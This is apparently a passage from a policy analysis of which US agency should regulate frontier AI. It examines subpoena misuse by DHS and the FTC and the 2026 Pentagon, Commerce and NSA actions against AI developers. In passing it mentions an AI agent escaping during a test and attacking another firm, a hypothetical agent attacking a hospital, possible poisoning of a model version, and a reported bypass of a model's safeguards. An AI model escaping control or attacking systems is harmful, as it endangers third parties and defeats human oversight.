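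In 2022 TSA doubled the reporting time to 24 hours and replaced many of the prescribed measures with goals, such as keeping an attack on the office network from spreading to the control systems. Each operator could propose how to meet them, but still needed TSA's approval for its plan and still had to test its defences. TSA therefore seems to have been correcting a hasty rule rather than giving in to the industry, although an agency captured by the industry might have made similar changes.

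This is the best evidence that the department can act quickly. The same evidence also suggests that an emergency AI rule should expire or come up for revision within months, since the officials who write it will probably get some of the engineering wrong. TSA did not propose permanent pipeline rules until November 2024.

### CISA's reporting rule and its workforce

CISA has been much slower with its own rule on reporting cyberattacks. In March 2022 Congress passed a law that would require companies in critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only once CISA issued a final rule. CISA's 2024 proposal would have covered about 316,000 organisations, many of which objected that it was too broad and duplicated what other agencies required. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule, moved its target to May 2026, and in February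 2026 announced another round of public meetings, leaving companies with no duty to report under the law four years after it passed.

The Kill Switch Act would give CISA 90 days to write its first AI rules. The agency could probably meet that deadline only by skipping most of the consultation that has delayed its reporting rule.

Homeland Security would also have fewer people to regulate frontier AI. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, had about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 and about 2,400 a year later, after dismissals, buyouts and resignations. The department also reassigned some of its cyber staff to immigration work, much as it had moved Coast Guard ships from other missions when migration by sea rose. A later administration could reverse these cuts if it could find the specialists.

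### A subpoena power with narrow limits

Congress gave CISA its first subpoena power in January 2021 so that it could identify the owners of vulnerable equipment it finds by scanning the internet. For example, a scan might find the control panel of a town's water pump open to anyone online. The scan reveals the panel's internet address but not its owner. The internet provider knows which customer has that address, but privacy law generally forbids it to tell the government without a legal demand. A subpoena lets CISA get the customer's name and send a warning.

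The law limits this power in several ways:

- CISA can use it only for systems related to critical infrastructure, which excludes home computers and personal phones.
- It can ask for basic customer details, such as a name and address, for at most 20 devices per subpoena. It cannot ask for the content of messages.
- It must notify the owner within seven days of learning who the owner is.
- It can pass the details to other federal agencies only in limited circumstances, usually with the owner's consent, and must normally delete personal information within six months.
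- It must report to Congress each year on how it used the power and publish a version of the report.

As with other administrative subpoenas, no judge approves these in advance. The power would do little to help regulate AI, since CISA can use it to find out who owns a machine but not what a model did on it. The 2022 reporting law gives CISA a second subpoena power, over companies that fail to report an incident, but that power depends on the unfinished rule.

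### The customs summons to Twitter

Other parts of Homeland Security have much broader powers over records. Under section 509 of the Tariff Act of 1930 (19 U.S.C. § 1509), customs officers can issue an administrative summons for records to check whether importers have paid what they owe.

In March 2017 an office of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) used this power to ask Twitter for the user names, phone numbers, addresses and other records behind @ALT_USCIS, an anonymous account that criticised the administration's immigration policy. Twitter sued on April 6, and CBP withdrew the summons the next day.

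The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CBP's Use of Examination and Summons Authority Under 19 U.S.C. § 1509* (2017) records CBP's explanation for the summons, that it was looking into possible crimes by its officials, including murder, theft and corruption. The inspector general, John Roth, found that the summons had nothing to do with imports or customs duties and that CBP may have exceeded its authority.

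Roth's staff also found that the same office had used customs summonses in at least 43 drug-smuggling cases between January 2015 and May 2017, although its own policy prohibited this. Those cases accounted for about a fifth of all the summonses it issued. The office used other summonses to investigate an agent accused of trying to sell government night-vision goggles on Craigslist, and employees suspected of faking illness to get time off.

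Most of this misuse was not political, and it began under the previous president. The investigators seem to have used the summons because it was easy to issue. After the scandal, CBP promised that four levels of officials, including a lawyer, would check each summons from that office. The DHS Office of Inspector General also wanted CBP to review how the whole agency had used the power, but when the report came out, CBP had not shown that it had done so.

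The new checks at one CBP office did not stop Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) from using the same statute. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which gives journalists legal help, describes two further cases. In 2018, ICE used a customs summons to look for the person who leaked a memo to an immigration law journal. In 2020, it used another to try to make BuzzFeed News identify a source.

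### The unmasking subpoenas of 2025 and 2026

On the morning of October 30, 2025, a retired man in Philadelphia read about Homeland Security's attempt to deport an asylum seeker to Afghanistan. He emailed the government's lawyer in the case and urged the department to apply "common sense and decency". About four hours later, the department sent Google an administrative subpoena for information about him and his account. Two and a half weeks after that, two federal agents and a police officer came to his home and questioned him about the email.

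He asked a court to cancel the subpoena on February 2, 2026, and the department withdrew it three days later. His lawyers wrote in the ACLU's *Notice of Voluntary Dismissal Pursuant to Rule 41(a)(1)(A)(i)* (2026) that they knew of five recent cases in which the department had dropped a demand after a challenge. Richard Salgado, who used to handle such demands at Google, calls this "mooting and scooting." Withdrawing the demand makes the case moot, so the agency avoids a ruling that would stop it from trying again.

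Two of the other cases involved people who monitored immigration agents:

- In September 2025 the department sought the owners of six accounts in Southern California. One of its targets had named a Border Patrol agent. A judge temporarily stopped Meta from complying, according to The Intercept's *Courts Block Meta From Sharing Anti-ICE Activists’ Instagram Account Info With Feds* (2025). The department withdrew the subpoena on November 24, the ACLU of Northern California's *J. Doe v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2025) reports.
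- In Pennsylvania it used customs summonses to ask Meta about the accounts of a group called Montco Community Watch. It withdrew them in January 2026, after both sides had filed their briefs and argued before a judge, according to the *Stipulation of Dismissal* (2026).

EFF, a digital rights group, has listed 15 such demands or groups of demands to technology companies since early 2025. The department withdrew nine fully and one in part. Companies handed over data in response to three, Google objected to another, and a court challenge to the remaining one was pending. None of these outcomes was a ruling on whether the demand was lawful.

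A Canadian who criticises President Trump and the department online brought the pending challenge. The department sent Google a customs summons for records including his location, according to ACLU-DC's *Doe v. Mullin* (2026). He had not entered the United States since 2015, his lawyers state in ACLU-DC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), so he was unlikely to have imported anything.

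These cases do not show how often the department misuses its subpoenas. Former officials and experts estimate that it issues thousands or perhaps tens of thousands a year, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS uses administrative subpoenas to obtain personal data from critics* (2026). Many are surely routine, but a demand usually becomes public only if the company tells its customer or the customer goes to court, so the known cases probably leave out many where the company quietly complied.

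### What happened when a judge said no

In the most troubling case, prosecutors charged two journalists, Georgia Fort and Don Lemon, over a protest they had covered, which disrupted a church service in Minnesota in January 2026. Both pleaded not guilty. Federal judges twice rejected the government's requests for warrants to obtain their YouTube account data, and one judge found no probable cause of a crime. The government then withdrew the requests.

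Less than a month later, Homeland Security sent Google a customs summons for YouTube account information and told it to keep the demand secret, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Is a 1509 Summons and How Is DHS Using It*, which summarises an investigation by *The Guardian*. Google refused because nothing connected the request to a customs case, but T-Mobile gave the department six months of Fort's phone records, covering more than 10,000 calls and texts. Fort did not find out until mid-July, when government lawyers produced the records.

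The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2026) dates the T-Mobile summons to January 20, two days after the protest, while EFF's list gives April 12. The later date would fit the account of the watchdog group POGO (2026), which says the department turned to summonses after the judge's refusal. Either way, Fort waited at least three months to learn that the government had a record of who she had been calling, possibly including confidential sources.

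Government lawyers argue that the customs statute lets the department investigate crimes under any law the old Customs Service administered. Chris Duncan, a former lawyer for the department, considers that reading far too broad, and Roth called the summons improper "under any circumstances".

The department also argues more generally that its officers face a growing number of threats. That is a serious reason to investigate some anonymous accounts, such as one that posts an officer's home address. In two cases on EFF's list, federal prosecutors replaced a withdrawn demand with a grand jury subpoena, so they may have had a real crime to investigate. But if they did, the department did not need to stretch a customs law, because prosecutors could use a grand jury subpoena.

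The threat argument also fails to explain some cases. David Streever of Rochester, New York, emailed ICE's acting director in 2026, comparing him to a Nazi and predicting that his conscience would torment him. Agents tried to find Streever at home, at an airport and at a hotel to give him a notice warning that he might have broken the law. In court, the government did not claim that the email was a threat it could prosecute. NPR's *Judge blocks DHS from acting against a man over a harsh email* (2026) reported that a judge ordered the department in September not to act on the notice or send him another like it while the case continues. The case did not involve a subpoena, but it shows what can happen once agents know a critic's name.

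### The FTC's demand to Media Matters

An independent commission can misuse its powers too. In May 2025 the FTC sent a civil investigative demand, its version of an administrative subpoena, to Media Matters, a left-leaning nonprofit that monitors the American media. The FTC was investigating whether advertisers had organised boycotts. Media Matters had reported that major companies' advertisements were appearing beside pro-Nazi posts on Elon Musk's platform X.

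The demand covered all of the group's studies of advertising on social media, the data and code needed to repeat them, its budgets, and its communications with a range of other organisations, according to an order of the D.C. Circuit (2025). Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand in August 2025 as probable retaliation for the group's journalism.

A company normally cannot challenge an agency's demand until the agency sues to enforce it. The appeals court recognised an exception for demands that threaten free speech, and refused by two votes to one to suspend the judge's order, according to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. The FTC withdrew its demand shortly after a hearing in April 2026, according to ACLU-DC's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026). *FTC Swears Off Media Matters' Boycott Probe, Forever* (Koenig, 2026) reported that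 the agency also signed a settlement promising never to send Media Matters a similar demand.

The FTC also withdrew a subpoena to NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and has accused the commission of retaliation. *FTC Tells DC Circ. No Harm From Dropped NewsGuard Probe* (Perlman, 2026) covers the appeal. In May 2026 a federal court found that the FTC's investigation of a transgender health nonprofit violated the First Amendment. The FTC sued the group a month later, according to Techdirt (2026), a technology blog that is strongly critical of the commission.

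Defenders of commissions can object that the FTC was by then independent only in name, because Trump had dismissed its two Democratic members two months before the demand to Media Matters. This is a good objection, and these cases don't show how a commission with secure members from both parties would have behaved. But such a commission is not immune either. In December 2022, when its members still had legal protection from dismissal, the FTC asked Twitter to name every journalist given access to its internal records. The FTC was enforcing a privacy order against Twitter and had a legitimate interest in who could see users' data. House Republicans still saw the request as harassment of a company whose new owner, Musk, had fallen out with the Democrats.

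### The FTC's investigation of AI companies

The FTC's most recent investigation shows why an AI regulator might need subpoenas. On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026). Two weeks later, *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reported that the FTC had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, which the agency confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

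The FTC wants documents about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and reportedly plans to question top executives (Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). Investigators could use the documents to compare what the companies told customers about safety with what their engineers wrote to one another. Until now, outsiders have depended mostly on the companies' own accounts of incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in.

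No new AI law was necessary, but consumer protection law is poorly suited to the problem. An agent that escapes during a test and attacks another firm may be very dangerous without deceiving or harming any of its developer's customers. The FTC also cannot order a model stopped before a hearing, and by early October it had not said whether it had found any violation.

The investigation looks much more legitimate than the demand to Media Matters, because it concerns real incidents and the conduct of the companies that received the subpoenas. Andrew Ferguson has chaired the FTC throughout, and he also helps lead the White House's AI task force. If the FTC later dropped its investigation of a company that had pleased the White House, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the evidence justified the decision.

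### Whether the agency or the safeguards matter more

The powers differ in who approves a demand and whether the person it concerns finds out.

| Power | Permitted purpose | Who approves it | Whether the target learns of it | Known use against critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's 2021 subpoena | Warning owners of vulnerable infrastructure systems | CISA | Yes, within seven days | None in the cases above |
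| Customs summons | Imports and customs duties | A Homeland Security official | Often only if the company tells them | Yes; several withdrawn after challenges |
| Immigration subpoena | Immigration enforcement | A Homeland Security official | Often only if the company tells them | Yes; several withdrawn after challenges |
| FTC demand | Unfair or deceptive practices and competition | An FTC commissioner | Yes, if the FTC sends it to the target | Yes; a court blocked one |

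Misuse seems to depend more on the safeguards than on the type of agency. Of the powers in the table, Homeland Security holds the narrowest and the two that its agents have stretched furthest. The FTC, which has a broad power, also targeted a critic of a presidential ally. Prosecutors have done similar things. The National Law Review's *Navigating DOJ and Administrative Subpoenas* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal court cancelled two Justice Department subpoenas in an investigation of Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, because it found an improper purpose.

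The evidence is far from conclusive. CISA and ICE do very different work, and few officials would be tempted to use a list of water pump owners against a critic. Nearly all the political cases also come from one president's two terms, so they may reflect the people in charge more than the law.

The type of agency does affect what the government can do with the information once it has it. The FTC can sue a company, while Homeland Security can send armed agents to people's homes and detain and deport non-citizens. EFF's list includes demands for the data of two international students who had attended a pro-Palestinian protest. An AI office in the same department as ICE would therefore need stricter limits on sharing information than one at the FTC.

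### Safeguards for an AI regulator's subpoenas

An AI regulator's subpoenas could expose ordinary people's private conversations. If an AI agent attacked a hospital, for example, the regulator might demand the developer's logs for that week. Those logs could contain millions of conversations, including some in which users criticised the government or asked about immigration law.

The statute should allow subpoenas only for narrow purposes, such as investigating a specified incident or checking that a developer has obeyed a particular rule. That limit is not enough by itself, because agents ignored a similar one in the customs law. Each demand should therefore name the incident or rule and explain why the records are relevant, so that the company's lawyers can see when it goes too far. Google could refuse the YouTube summons because it was obviously outside the customs law's purpose.

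The regulator should also limit what information it shares with other agencies. In the hospital case, it could share technical details of the attack with CISA but would need a court's permission to give users' names to ICE or to prosecutors. Without this limit, other agencies could use the regulator to get records they could not lawfully demand themselves. An exception for immediate threats to life would be reasonable, provided the regulator recorded each use.

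People should know when the government obtains their data. Fort could not challenge a summons she had never seen, whereas Media Matters could go to court quickly because the FTC had sent its demand directly to the group. Agencies often ask companies to keep demands secret, and many comply even though such requests usually have no legal force. Common Dreams' *Jayapal and Wyden Demand Probe of 'Unlimited Surveillance' and Subpoena Abuses* describes a letter from two Democratic members of Congress about one such request. According to the letter, on July 8, 2025, ICE asked Harvard University to keep three subpoenas secret, and the department announced them in a press release the next day. Notice can help a real suspect destroy evidence, so a judge should be able to delay it for a limited time.

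Requiring a judge's approval for every demand would slow the regulator down. Approval is probably unnecessary for a company's own test results, which contain little information about private individuals and which courts already let agencies demand on slight suspicion. But the regulator should need a judge's approval to demand users' identities or conversations. Judges can approve urgent warrants by telephone, so this need not cause much delay in an emergency. The judges in Minnesota provided a real check, and the government avoided it only because another law let officials approve their own demand.

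Finally, the regulator should publish how many subpoenas it issues, for what purposes, and how many it withdraws after a challenge. Reddit appears to be the only technology company that publishes separate figures for Homeland Security, which sent it 21 subpoenas in the second half of 2025. EFF has had to sue for the department's records. Publishing the counts would take little work and would let Congress notice a pattern without waiting for a series of lawsuits. Congress could also let courts decide whether a subpoena was lawful even after the agency has withdrawn it. The agency would then gain much less by withdrawing a subpoena to avoid a ruling.

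## Security powers used against an AI developer in 2026

In 2026 the US government used powers designed to counter foreign sabotage, smuggling and spying against American AI companies. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic's models from military work, the Commerce Department restricted two of those models under export law, and the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause some of their research. Congress had passed no AI law for these officials to apply, but the three episodes are the best evidence so far of how they act when they can quickly restrict a frontier developer.

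### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude, Anthropic's main product, in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) points out that the company did allow weapons development and offensive cyber operations.

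On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new term. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk if it refused, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk implied that it was a danger to national security, while invoking the Act implied that it was essential.

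Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

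Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, then wrote a four-page memorandum on the risk, dated March 2. Hegseth signed the formal designation under two statutes on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, one in a federal trial court in California and one in the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, because challenges under the statutes go to different courts.

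### The California judgment

On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*. The case concerned 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its national security systems. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. Congress passed the law because it was worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code in the global technology trade. Lin held that the law covers secret attacks, and that a company that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary.

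Michael's memorandum was the government's only analysis of the danger. Its main claim, that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, was wrong. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government then dropped the claim and argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could try that. Anthropic differed from them only in that officials said they no longer trusted it.

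The memorandum also said that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found that the government had punished the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Government lawyers answered that the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term privately. But similar restrictions had applied for two years, during which the department granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance and recorded no supply chain concern.

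Lin also ruled that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. A single exchange of letters could have corrected the mistake about remote access. The statute also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but he sent six committees identical letters that discussed no such measures. The department's own rules required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote it instead.

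Lin sided with the government on some points. She rejected the claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. But the government did not defend Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute authorised such a ban.

### Why "manipulate" decided the second case

Four weeks later, the government won *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) in the D.C. Circuit by two votes to one. The case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The government had already told the appeals court that Lin's decision did not help Anthropic in this case because the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

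| | Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Catch-all for harmful acts | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Bad motive required | Yes | No |
| Notice before the exclusion | Required, because the government showed no urgency | Notice afterwards was enough |
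| Why the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

FASCSA's definition also mentions sabotage and malicious functions, but it covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation so as to deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, gave "manipulate" its ordinary meaning. The court counted Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation because Anthropic thereby controls how Claude works. The company's intentions did not matter under this reading, though RedState quotes Katsas as having "no reason to doubt" that it acted "with noble intentions".

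The majority accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive under the other law, so the two rulings are compatible on the definitions. The law the majority applied replaced "adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate", which gave the Secretary power over a supplier that nobody had accused of attacking anything.

The majority also had evidence that Claude might not do what the military wanted. Its restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. In January an Anthropic executive had asked about Claude's part in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". Herbert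 Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court relied on Anthropic's control over training and updates because the government had abandoned its claim about access after installation.

The Northern District of California had viewed the same incidents very differently. According to Lin, the best-documented refusals happened because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the overseas operation. These facts weaken the case for an emergency, but the general worry is still fair, because a military that builds a model into its weapons needs to know what the model will refuse to do, and a supplier can change that in the next version.

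The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal. It argues that officials who answer to the public should set the terms of war, and that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto. This is a strong reason for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude but a weaker one for branding Anthropic a security risk, especially as Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

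The court answered that ending the contracts for the same stated reasons would have stigmatised Anthropic just as much. According to the National Law Review, the court also accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude, and noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion.

Both courts were applying the same Constitution, so different definitions cannot explain why they disagreed about free speech and prior notice. They disagreed partly because they reviewed different actions. Lin also reviewed the president's order to every agency and Hegseth's commercial boycott, which looked much more like punishment than a purchasing decision. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which it saw as a dispute over a contract term. It noted that the department had kept pursuing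 a deal during years of Anthropic's public advocacy.

FASCSA lets the Secretary act before giving notice if an "urgent national security interest" requires it, yet the department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. It could have urgently needed to keep Claude out of new systems while taking longer to replace it in old ones, but a few days' notice would hardly have mattered on that timetable. In a case brought by the Chinese company Hesai, the D.C. Circuit had also ruled in August that the government should have given notice before labelling the company a "Chinese military company", because the government had shown no particular need for haste.

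### Judge Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the majority had read "manipulate" in isolation. When a list of specific acts ends with a general phrase, courts often limit the phrase to acts of the same kind. The acts before "otherwise manipulate" include sabotage and maliciously adding functions, so Henderson would have limited the phrase to subversive or deceptive conduct. If the phrase covers every deliberate design choice, Congress had little reason to mention sabotage.

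In the dissent, quoted by MeriTalk, Henderson also worried that any company in a similar dispute must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The National Law Review notes that a company that rents out software can usually cut off a customer that does not pay. Because the company could use this feature to "deny" the government the use of a product, the majority's reading might make an ordinary feature a supply chain risk.

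The majority's best textual point is that Congress used broader words in 2018 than in the older law, and courts usually assume such changes are deliberate. But Henderson's reading seems better overall because it gives each part of the definition an effect, while the majority's reading leaves the Secretary's own judgment as almost the only limit. The Secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available, but those requirements did little to restrain Hegseth.

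On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes Anthropic's objection that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor. The company also objected to how the panel treated the procedural lapses. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority had considered them harmless because hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

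Seventeen former national security officials, who served under presidents of both parties, supported the request. They argued in a filing that the decision came before the reasons for it (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). They also warned that developers will build fewer safeguards if the Pentagon can punish developers it dislikes. The government replied on November 18 that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

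The full D.C. Circuit had not decided by November 20 whether to take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects that it will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the exclusion stays in force despite the California judgment, because the government needed to win only one of the two cases. Contractors must keep Claude out of their Pentagon work, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to treat the exclusion as an active requirement.

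### The June export order

The Commerce Department used a different security power on June 12. It ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because Amazon had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so Fable 5 went offline for everyone for 18 days.

The legal dispute was about the word "export". Sending Fable 5's weights to a company in Singapore would plainly be an export, because the company could run the model itself. But a customer in Singapore who uses Fable 5 over the internet only sends questions and receives answers, and the weights stay on the provider's servers. In 2009 guidance, the Commerce Department treated renting out computing power over the internet as a service, not as an export of the software behind it.

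The government could reasonably reply that export law also covers technical information, so an answer explaining how to build a controlled weapon could itself be an export. Someone who bypassed the safeguards might obtain such answers repeatedly. That argument would support restrictions on dangerous requests, but it is a weak justification for banning every foreign user, including those who want help with a spreadsheet.

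Legion, a customer of the developer, sued. Such a case is difficult for a customer because Congress exempted most export control work from the statute that people normally use to challenge agencies. The constitutional claims that remain suit the developer better than its customers. If the government lifts the ban before the court rules, the court usually has nothing left to decide. A business that could not operate for 18 days may therefore have no practical remedy, even if the government misread the law.

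The government defends the order on the grounds that it led to better safeguards. That is plausible, since a developer that cannot sell its newest model has a strong reason to repair it quickly. But the ban may not have been necessary, because Anthropic might have made the same repairs within days if officials had shown it the flaw. This defense also leaves out the harm to users who had done nothing wrong. Rasser's proposed review agency would normally have ordered only a repair and closer monitoring.

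Commerce is a civilian department with economists, trade officials and its own centre for testing AI models, yet its use of a security power here produced a blunter result than many people would expect from Homeland Security. The Kill Switch Act's narrower triggers would probably not have let Homeland Security act on the same facts, so the statute's wording mattered more than which department held the power.

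### The NSA's request on cryptography

In early December the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic, without a formal order, to pause their work on cryptography and leave further research to small teams in close contact with the agency, *The New York Times* reported on December 3. The companies had told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to an Axios report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026).

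Encryption protects bank transfers, medical records and military messages, and replacing a weak method across millions of systems takes years. If a company published a new attack, criminals could use it long before most organisations had changed their software. Intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the research. On December 2 the NSA told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to newer encryption, citing what the companies had found.

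Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre supported part of this account. He said the discovery was new and valid but that there was "no immediate danger", according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. His statement makes it unlikely that the NSA invented the threat. However, his centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's codebreaking agency, so it is a poor judge of whether codebreakers should control the research.

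The NSA has a conflict of interest because it protects American communications but also reads foreign ones. A new way to break encryption would help it read foreign communications until someone fixed the weakness. If small teams reported to the NSA, the agency would learn of each discovery first and could influence when everyone else did. Outsiders have reason to worry because the NSA reportedly planted a weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator. In 2015 Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, persuaded the House by 383 votes to 43 to stop the government's standards institute from consulting the NSA on altering cryptographic standards, but Congress removed the provision from the final bill. Massie now predicts that AI will expose any secret weaknesses that remain.

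The companies replied in a joint statement on December 5 that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and they did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser also favours careful disclosure but argues against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

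The reports do not mention any legal power behind the request, so the companies could refuse. But a company that had watched the Pentagon exclude Anthropic in March might not feel free to. A request also leaves a developer with little to challenge in court, and the public has no official document explaining what the NSA wanted or for how long.

Axios reported a wider practice in which the NSA vets unreleased models much more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. It also reported that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. Freedom Bunker reports that Axios compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". If the description is accurate, a security agency already does part of a regulator's job, and Congress would be deciding whether to replace or formalise that role.

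### Definitions, speed, reasons and review

In both formal cases, officials gained power by reading an existing word broadly. They read "manipulate" to cover safety training and "export" to cover a conversation with a chatbot. Neither reading required a new rule, so limits on a regulator's power to update definitions, such as those in the FRONTIER Act, would not be enough. Congress should also test each term against an unfriendly reading. The undefined "use patterns" in the Kill Switch Act would fail that test. The major questions doctrine might block the most ambitious readings, but only after a long court case.

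The government acted quickly each time, but speed was not always useful. The Pentagon issued a formal designation four days after the public announcement, although it planned to keep using Claude for months. Speed made more sense for the flaw in Fable 5, which people could have exploited immediately. An AI law could require an official who skips prior notice to name the harm that would occur during the notice period. Hegseth would have struggled to do that, but Commerce might have been able to for a narrow restriction.

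Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions 17 days after Anthropic sued. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It then took 200 days to decide the case, even on an expedited schedule. The Kill Switch Act would send appeals to the same court. If a developer lost its model on March 1, 2027, appealed that day and waited equally long, the decision would come on September 17.

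Internal review did not help much either. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the Pentagon reconsidered its own decision and reaffirmed it on June 3, three months after making it. Reconsideration under the Kill Switch Act would be faster, but the decision-maker would still be reviewing its own decision.

Written reasons were more valuable because others could check them. Michael's memorandum was short and partly wrong, but it made a specific technical claim that Anthropic could disprove and the government had to abandon. Nobody can check the NSA's reasoning in the same way. A regulator that must keep some evidence secret could still give the developer an unclassified summary before acting, and give a judge the secret evidence.

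These episodes provide less evidence about whether independence would have helped. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, both designed to be independent, followed the president's order against Anthropic within days, months before the Supreme Court ended most protection from dismissal. On February 28, one day after the president's post, the nuclear commission refused a request to use Claude. The Federal Reserve, which has the strongest protection, was among the few bodies in the lawsuit for which there was no evidence of participation, although it may have had no reason to act. All of them were deciding what software to use, which is very different from deciding whether a model is safe. Still, their response suggests that formal independence offers little protection against a direct public instruction from the president.

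Separating the regulator from the customer might have made more difference. Michael wanted a contract term from the same company whose dangers he was assessing. Homeland Security also buys AI, and it blocked its own staff from using Anthropic's tools after the president's post. If it became the regulator, its officials could face the same temptation to use a safety power to win a commercial dispute. The Commerce Department would also have a conflict of interest, though probably a smaller one, because it does not handle weapons or border enforcement.

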